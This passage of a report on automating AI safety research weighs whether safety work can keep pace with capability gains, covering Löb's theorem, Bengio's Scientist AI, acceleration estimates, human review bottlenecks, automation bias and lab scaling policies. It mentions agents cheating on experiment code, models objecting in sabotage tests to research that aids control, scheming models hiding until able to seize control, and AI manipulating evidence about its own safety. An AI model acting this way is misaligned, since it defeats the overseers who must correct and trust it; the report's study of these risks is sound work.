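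Carlsmith accepts that the pessimists could be right. Perhaps no amount of expert-level research is enough, even with the help of intermediate systems. He also points out that an AI system that escaped human control would eventually have to solve the alignment problem itself to build successors that shared its aims.

### Löb's theorem and successors

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), MIRI researchers Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a mathematical version of that last problem. They considered an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and asked whether it could approve a successor that follows the same rule. They call agents that can do this *tiling*, because each one reproduces the pattern of the one before.

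The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "*T* proves P". The theorem states:

if *T* proves (□P → P), then *T* proves P

The statement in brackets means "if *T* proves P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only when it can also prove P itself, even though anyone who trusts *T* would accept the statement for every P.

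Now suppose that an agent reasoning in *T* wants to build a smarter successor that also reasons in *T*. It cannot predict which actions the successor will take, since it would then have no need for a smarter one. It has to approve them all in advance, by proving the following for every possible action *b*:

if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe

By Löb's theorem, *T* would then also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. An agent whose axioms lead only to true conclusions therefore cannot approve its successor in this general way, even though the successor would reason exactly as it does.

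The agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the added assumption that everything *T*₀ proves is true. *T*₂ adds the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀ can trust a successor that uses *T*₉, which can trust one that uses *T*₈. The tenth successor uses *T*₀ and cannot approve another this way. Each agent reasons from weaker assumptions than the last, even though it is meant to be more capable.

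Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in simple, deterministic settings. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers, partly answers this with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually learns to trust its own later judgements. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 80%, it gives the statement at least 80% now. This avoids the obstacle because the algorithm does not have to prove that its later judgements are right. But it needs far too much computation to be practical, and it trusts a later version of itself about mathematics, which is easier than trusting a different system's aims.

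Löb's theorem is much less of an obstacle for trained models such as Claude, because nobody expects one model to prove that the next is safe. Sonnet 5 improved Opus 4.8 by trial and error, and people judged the result from audit scores. A laboratory can accept a successor on strong but inconclusive evidence, which the theorem does not limit.

Even for formal proofs, the theorem applies only to an agent that has to justify its own axioms. People can trust a proof assistant's kernel for reasons other than a proof in its own system, then require every generation of agents to submit proofs to that same kernel. This could secure a well-defined part of the laboratory, such as a gate on the network, through any number of generations.

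### AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes to avoid relying on a trustworthy agent at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a *Scientist AI*, which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would produce theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty, so the system would not commit to one theory when several fit the data equally well. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

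A Scientist AI could replace Agent 0. People could ask it whether a proposed training method would make a model deceptive, and it would have no hidden aim that gave it a reason to lie. Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

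Small risks would still add up. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm. An agent that took 10,000 independent actions just below this limit would have about a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once. Agents that run for months would need a far stricter limit, and the risk estimates would have to be accurate for very rare events.

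It is also unclear how much research a system without goals could do. The agents in the 2026 experiments were useful because they could run experiments themselves. A Scientist AI could recommend the most informative experiment, but people or other agents would have to carry it out. If people automated that step with a program that repeatedly queried the Scientist AI for the action that would best achieve a goal and then took that action, they would have turned the Scientist AI into an agent.

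It is unclear whether training can produce such a system. A model that predicts human writing well has to represent people who have goals, and developers would need evidence that it had not acquired goals of its own. That evidence would have to come from the same tests and internal measurements they use on agents. The proposal makes the first link easier to trust only if verifying that a system has no goals is easier than verifying that it has good ones.

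### Enhanced human researchers

Carlsmith also considers making human researchers more capable instead of relying on AI. The most ambitious method is *whole brain emulation*, copying a person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. An emulated researcher might be able to work much faster than a human one and could be copied many times. It would probably already have human values, so people would not have to work out how to give it them.

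*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* cites a proposal to emulate 50 alignment researchers and run them at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about 9,600 years of work every week, which would match the speed Leike hopes for from automated researchers. But nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and research towards it could show developers how the brain works, helping them build more powerful AI before anyone succeeds in emulating one.

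Biological enhancement would be less ambitious. Yudkowsky has suggested looking for genes associated with great intellectual achievement, then finding a treatment that would have a similar effect in adults, since he thinks there is no time to raise a new generation. AI might help with the biology, which would not require it to reason about human psychology or computer security. Even so, he thinks an AI system smart enough to do this work would probably kill everyone.

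Carlsmith supports careful and ethical research on human enhancement but does not think people should count on it. Enhancement would probably take a long time, and developers would have to hold back more capable AI while they waited for it. Biologically enhanced people would also be slower than AI systems, and nobody could copy them or directly inspect and alter their thoughts.

Some people favour enhancement because they think expert-level AI researchers could never solve alignment, however many there were. He also says they need to explain why enhanced people would succeed. One possible answer is that enhanced people could be smarter than any expert-level AI and still be trustworthy. That is more plausible for someone with a modest biological enhancement than for an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, which would live through about 27 years every day. Its values might change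 a great deal in that time, and the other researchers would have only days to notice.

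## Whether safety research can keep pace with capability research

Safety research can succeed and still come too late. If a laboratory needs a year to work out how to align its next system and only six months to build it, it has to wait or go ahead without the answer. AI agents speed up both safety and capability research, so automation could shorten or lengthen this delay.

### Two feedback loops

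Carlsmith describes the problem with a simplified model of one developer. The *capability frontier* is the most powerful AI system the developer has built, and the *safety range* is the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. The developer has to keep the frontier within the safety range all the way up to superintelligence.

AI can raise both the capability frontier and the safety range, meaning the level of capability that people can handle safely. In the *capability feedback loop*, AI systems do a growing share of the research that makes AI systems more capable. In the *safety feedback loop*, they do a growing share of the work that keeps people safe, including alignment research, risk assessment and helping institutions coordinate. The safety loop can be the slower of the two and still be enough if it helps people hold the frontier back until the safety range catches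 up.

Safety agents run on the models that capability research produces, so a better model can also improve safety research. But the laboratory gets that help only after it has built the model, which then needs supervision itself. Carlsmith points out that an alignment MVP could fail because it arrived too late, or because the developer gave it too little computing power, money or staff.

### Why the slowest human step matters

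The earlier calculation with Amdahl's law assumed that machines do their share of the work instantly. More generally, if AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and people do the rest at their old pace:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI works 50 times faster than people in both fields, and does 95% of capability research but only 80% of safety research. A capability project that used to take 100 days now takes 5 days of human work and 1.9 days of AI work, so the field runs about 14 times faster. A 100-day safety project now takes 20 days of human work and 1.6 days of AI work, which is about 4.6 times faster. The 95% and 80% shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

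| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 50 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

Faster agents would hardly help a field that is 80% automated. Even instant agents would only raise the speed-up from 4.6 to 5, whereas halving the human share of the work would raise it to 8.5. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude has written more code. A laboratory can always remove that constraint by reviewing less, but in safety research the review is often what makes the result trustworthy.

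Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, however fast they work. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the pace of AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would require about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, which Greenblatt takes to mean researchers working roughly 40 times faster.

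Under Amdahl's formula, the two estimates correspond to fairly similar shares of time spent on work that AI can speed up, 62% for Greenblatt's guess and 51% for Anthropic's, even though the estimates themselves look far apart. At 51%, doing that work infinitely fast would barely double the overall pace. A forecast of how much AI will speed up either field therefore depends heavily on this share, which is hard to measure.

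### How much AI speeds up capability research

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* noted in January 2026 that evidence on this question comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. In September, Anthropic published a prototype *R&D Automation Index*, which rates the company's AI research and development tasks on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

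Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. These self-reported figures come from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-made work is risky. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. The 26% cannot simply replace *f* in Amdahl's formula, because people still spend time supervising those tasks.

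Anthropic has also published estimates of the acceleration. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report that accompanies the model) put it at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). That did not establish a doubling. The Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7 times.

An outside estimate from METR followed on 5 November, after eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. METR was confident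 that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly to AI assisting human researchers, but was very unsure of that percentage.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. METR thinks the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. The benchmarks use tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to take more on trust than METR would like. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details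 were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, those using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports on similar grounds, including its small sample and the framing of its questions.

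### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubling could be a one-time gain, or it could lead to further gains. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Automating all the research would not guarantee this, since progress could still slow as new ideas became harder to find.

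In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

The first quantity is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled every year. An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same capability with less training compute. For the third quantity, they estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a value of 6.5. The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

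Suppose that a new model is one point better and research becomes 15% more productive. In time, algorithms become about 15% more efficient, which makes the next model roughly one point better too (15 × 0.065 ≈ 1), without any extra people or chips.

There is almost no direct evidence on the second quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. They assumed no gain in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, one point of progress leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.3 more, and the effect dies out.

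This estimate combines a productivity figure for one model with the score of another, and the fourfold gain is self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues think that gain is very likely too high. If so, the real return is even further below 15%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they see plenty of signs that the return has been rising. A return of 15% per point would require productivity to rise about ninefold over the same 16 points. The 12-fold gain in October's polls is larger than that, but it came from a newer model that is presumably more than 16 points ahead of 3.7 Sonnet. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

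METR's finding is consistent with this calculation, because Anthropic's inputs kept growing during the year and its progress could therefore double in speed without sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar distinction using a different model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Progress can be rapid while the feedback is still too weak to amplify itself, and the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. A laboratory that watches only how fast its models improve might therefore notice self-amplifying feedback too late.

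An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of acceleration a growth spurt. Shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments, could also end one. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and was not confident in the conclusion.

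### Does safety research have the lower share?

No published estimate shows how much AI has sped up safety research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that existing data do not show whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety, and they propose metrics to track this. Until someone collects such data, the assumption that safety research is less automated than capability research rests on arguments about the nature of the work.

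Safety research could fall behind capability research if AI improves fastest at narrow tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, than in the broad ones that matter for messier work. Agents with narrow capabilities could do a large part of capability research. They could also search for training methods that reduce a measured failure, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, but they would help much less with deciding what a set of honesty tests shows about the next system.

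Safety tests can also be slow. To be 95% confident that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one in 10,000 assignments, a laboratory would have to observe about 30,000 assignments without a single case. If the harm only appears after a month of work, those assignments would take 2,500 years of agent time. The laboratory could run the tests in parallel, but it would have to pay for all of them, and each would still take at least a month unless a simulation could safely speed up the work. Capability researchers mostly want to know a model's average performance, and a few hundred tasks may be enough to measure that.

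Human attention does not grow with the number of agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Its monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and only about 50 of those reached a person. Anthropic would need many more reviewers or much better automatic filters to maintain even this level of human oversight as the number of agents grows.

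Safety research also gets far fewer resources. In one week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research and development compute to safety, by its own count. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the company cautions that this is an imperfect measure of effort, because safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much compute as training a frontier model.

In the same week, however, safety accounted for about 12% of the compute in AI-driven research and development, twice its share of the total. If that total includes the AI-driven work, safety compute was about twice as likely as other compute to be used in AI-driven work, which is the opposite of what the illustrative shares of 80% and 95% assume. These figures cover only one week at one company, and a few compute-heavy training runs directed by humans could account for the difference.

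Safety research might benefit more than capability research from cheap AI labour because it needs less compute. The agents in the ten-failures study, for example, needed only short training runs on small models. If capability researchers spend much of their time waiting for large experiments, as Greenblatt's estimate suggests, faster-thinking agents will speed up their work less than the work of researchers who run small experiments. Safety research loses this advantage when answering a question requires the largest models.

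The two fields also share many tools and problems. An agent that writes and debugs experiments for one can do so for the other, and Carlsmith points out that an agent that cheats on its code can ruin a capability experiment too. Companies want to sell agents that do what customers ask and report their failures honestly, so they have a commercial reason to solve part of the alignment problem. But customers reward companies only for fixing faults that customers notice, and they would not notice a scheming model that behaved perfectly until it had a chance to seize control.

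There is therefore a strong case that the final judgement of whether a system is safe will lag behind capability research, but the case is fairly weak for finding methods that might make it safer. A laboratory could have hundreds of promising methods and no quick way to test whether any of them works on a system that could do serious harm. By Amdahl's law, this testing would then limit the pace of safety research as a whole. OpenAI wrote in the post announcing its automated research intern that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

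### Buying time

If people cannot speed up safety research enough, they can try to slow capability research down. At the illustrative speeds, cutting capability research to about a third of its pace would let safety research keep up. Pausing capability research for a month would allow as much safety research as humans used to do in 4.6 months if the safety agents kept working, but only one month's worth if they were switched off too.

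A pause produces more safety research if it comes later, when agents can do more of the work. But waiting is also riskier, because the models will be more dangerous by then and the developer may misjudge when to stop.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented evidence that AI was speeding up the company's own development, and called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development worldwide. The Next Web reports that the mechanism would have to be verifiable and cover several laboratories in several countries. Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who was ahead.

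More than 1,350 people at frontier AI companies have made a similar request by signing a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The signatories include senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter. They are asking for the means to slow down, so they don't have to agree on when to use them.

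In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up (quoted in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic also committed to hosting independent evaluators with access to its internal systems and data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

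OpenAI says it will respond to an unacceptable safety risk with measures that include slowing or stopping the development or deployment of its systems. That leaves the company to decide when a risk is unacceptable, while its competitors carry on.

A joint slowdown would need a way to check that everyone was complying. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their compute. Information about compute would not be enough by itself. METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, so the acceleration could have gone entirely undetected under an agreement that limited only that growth. Inspectors would also need to see benchmark scores for unreleased models, since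 the full speed-up appears only when those are included.

Companies may resist sharing such data because it could help competitors go faster, which is the reason McCandlish gave. Inspectors bound by confidentiality could see the evidence without publishing it, but the public would have to trust them, as it now has to trust METR.

So far, Anthropic has sped up while its chief executive has argued for slowing down. It says it expects its published measurements would change if developers coordinated on pacing, which implies it is waiting for others to join. It also planned to sell shares to the public in November, and investors may not welcome slower progress. McCandlish has promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and new safety measures.

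Political resistance could slow AI development even without such an agreement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. But a shortage of data centres could reduce the computing power available for safety research as well as capability research, unless laboratories protected the share used for safety.

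## Which decisions remain with people, and who answers for them

People currently decide whether a laboratory slows down, keeps training its next model or releases it. They might keep such decisions because AI systems do not yet make them well enough, or because a decision needs someone who has the authority to make it and a duty to answer for the result.

Only the first reason weakens as AI systems improve. People vote to authorise a government, not to predict who will win, so a program that predicted every result correctly would not be a reason to cancel elections.

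Someone can also have the authority to make a decision without the ability to evaluate it. If board members approve a safety case they cannot follow, they have the right to do so and may lose their posts after a disaster, but their approval adds little protection.

### Four decisions

Deciding what an AI system should be aligned to is partly a factual matter. AI could survey what millions of people want, find contradictions in a draft set of rules and predict how a model trained on those rules would behave. But someone also has to decide whose wishes prevail when a user, the developer and the public disagree, and better predictions will not settle that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan for AI to search the company's development records for training that departs from its public constitution, which describes how its models should behave. Under that plan, people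 choose the aims and AI does much of the checking. A model that chose its successor's aims would also have a conflict of interest. In the sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, some models objected to research that would make AI systems easier to control.

AI could take over estimating risk, but not deciding whether to accept it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case has to show that a system is *acceptably* safe in its context. Evidence can show how likely a system is to be scheming, but whether that risk is acceptable depends on who would suffer, what they stand to gain and whether anyone asked them. Most people who would suffer in a catastrophe do not work for an AI company, and it is hard to see what gives a company's staff the authority to accept the risk for them.

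Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. They think society should decide how far that is, but they don't propose a way for it to decide. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they also leave open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. One of their suggested measures is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A computer can calculate it, but somebody has to choose the value at which developers must show better safeguards.

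A laboratory could automate the decision to deploy by adopting a rule, such as releasing any model whose estimated chance of scheming is below 1 in 10,000. People would still have chosen the threshold and the estimation method, and they would owe an explanation if a model that passed did serious harm. They would also give up the chance to notice that a particular model was unlike any they had considered when they wrote the rule.

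A machine can reasonably stop a training run without asking anyone, because speed matters and a mistaken stop usually wastes only time and money. Restarting the run exposes people to the risk again, so someone who can answer for that decision needs to make it. But some stops could be dangerous. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Switching off the models that guard a laboratory could leave it open to attack, so people need to decide beforehand which systems an automatic stop may affect.

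### The responsibility gap

People normally hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible because that party could have predicted and controlled its behavior. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither could have predicted. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody then has enough control to be blamed fairly, so society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

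Automated safety research could produce such a case. Suppose one agent invents a training method, another approves the code, and a third writes the report that leads staff to adopt it. The method then makes the next model deceptive in a way that no person or agent foresaw. The staff member who signed the report neither designed the method nor understood it in detail.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions meant to prevent such gaps. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the *tracing* condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood both what the system could do and that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

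Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A research agent could work alone for a week and satisfy both if it reliably stopped when its experiment became dangerous and the scientist who started it understood its abilities. But a manager's signature on a safety case may not satisfy the tracing condition if the case is based on a thousand studies that no person has understood.

In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that the responsibility gap exists. If everyone took proper care and harm still followed, they argue, nobody is to blame, so there is no gap. If someone did not take proper care, the blame belongs to the designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed an unacceptable level of risk. They think the real danger is a *control gap*, in which a machine's behaviour falls short of the standard of control it ought to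 meet.

Their argument is persuasive for AI laboratories. A company that runs agents it cannot predict has chosen to do so, and it can answer for that choice even if it could not have foreseen the specific harm. But saying that blame belongs to "the designers" helps little when hundreds of people and thousands of agents contributed to a decision. People can also owe an explanation for a harm that was nobody's fault, as when investigators question the pilots after an unavoidable crash. So whichever side is right about blame, a laboratory has good reason to name the person who will answer for a decision before the decision is made.

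Naming the wrong person creates a different problem, because someone who had little control over a system can end up taking the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A junior reviewer with 200 agent-written methods to approve by Friday would be an example.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to point out. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though they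 knew the gauges were always right.

Experts also tend to follow automated suggestions, even when they are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

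A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues provides similar evidence for text written by language models. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a model. Half of the doctors received sound advice throughout and scored about 85%. The rest received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored about 73%. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases where they appeared by about 23 percentage points.

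None of these people were reviewing AI safety research, where reviewers might have more time and more reason to be suspicious. But the students and radiologists had independent evidence, such as the gauge or the image. Reviewers of alignment research often have nothing as reliable to compare an agent's conclusion with, which could make their task harder.

Faults are also easier to miss when they are rare. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 2.4% of their agents' methods, so a person reading those methods would accept about 40 for every one they should reject. A long series of sound results could easily make that person more likely to miss a fault, although reading research differs from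 visual search.

Reviewers also have to keep up with the output. Faros AI reports in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), using data from more than 10,000 software developers, that teams with high AI use merged 98% more code changes and that review time rose by 91%. Faros sells software for measuring developers' work, and teams that use AI heavily may differ in other ways, so the figures do not prove that AI caused the delay, but they fit Anthropic's experience that human review has become a constraint. A laboratory with a growing queue can hire more reviewers, produce less, review only a sample, or review faster, which makes automation bias worse.

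A laboratory can measure how much control its reviewers have by planting known faults in the work they review. Airports test luggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. The reviewers' approval is informative if they catch 18 of 20 planted faults, but largely a formality if they catch only five. The test is reliable only if the planted faults resemble the ones AI agents make, and nobody can plant a kind of mistake that no person has thought of.

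### What the companies' own rules require

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have rules about models that can automate AI research. Most of these rules put a person in charge of some decision, but that person nearly always works for the company.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, a model can cross the threshold for automated research by meeting either of two conditions. The first is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate even more. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast, which is close to a doubling, but the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI.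 Anthropic decides whether these conditions are met.

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company must get an outside review of its risk report if the public version omits important information. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

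The policy requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, to approve each risk report and decide what to do about development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, usually see the report only afterwards. They must approve it only when a major part of the argument for going ahead is that other companies' models already create similar risks.

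Anthropic also recommends that developers at this threshold allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety, since those systems may by then be doing much of the research. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unconditionally.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two relevant thresholds. A model reaches one when people have used it to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. At either level, an internal "governance function" must use a safety case to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the company releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use. Google DeepMind lists automating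 AI research as one such use, so people decide whether to allow the automation itself. However, the company can develop the model further without that approval if security is adequate, and it does not say who makes up the governance function. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

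OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as one of its main categories of risk. Under its 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level if it is as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career engineering assistant. The Critical level is reached if AI research is fully automated, or if progress runs at about five times the 2024 rate for several months. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before a High-level model is deployed, and also during development for a Critical-level model. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*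 (2026).

In September OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are not yet a condition for training. The company's guidelines would also require approval from several senior managers, who would review the case and could each veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The executives in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

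Giving each manager a veto stops more dangerous runs than a majority vote does, but it also blocks more safe ones. Suppose three managers each recognise 60% of dangerous runs, independently of one another. If any of them can stop a run, they stop 94% of the dangerous ones (1 − 0.4³), compared with 65% under a majority vote. If each also wrongly objects to 10% of safe runs, again independently, they block 27% of them, compared with about 3% under a majority vote. If all three rely on the same AI-written summary, they may make the same mistakes, and the share of dangerous runs they stop could fall towards 60%.

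### Laws and the White House accord

Current laws mostly require companies to document and report how they manage risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes risks from using their models internally, send the state summaries of those risks, and report serious incidents. No official has to approve a training run or a release. Illinois SB 315 concerns independent audits, which also check a company's conduct rather than give it permission to proceed.

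The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, a company decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends a report to the EU's AI Office, but does not need the Office's approval to release the model. These duties apply to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the Californian and European duties, applies to models the company deploys externally and, in some cases, to internal ones that might circumvent oversight.

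The Act's article on human oversight is more relevant to automated research. It calls for people who can interpret a system's output, disregard it, stop the system and stay alert to automation bias. But it covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI research is not one of them.

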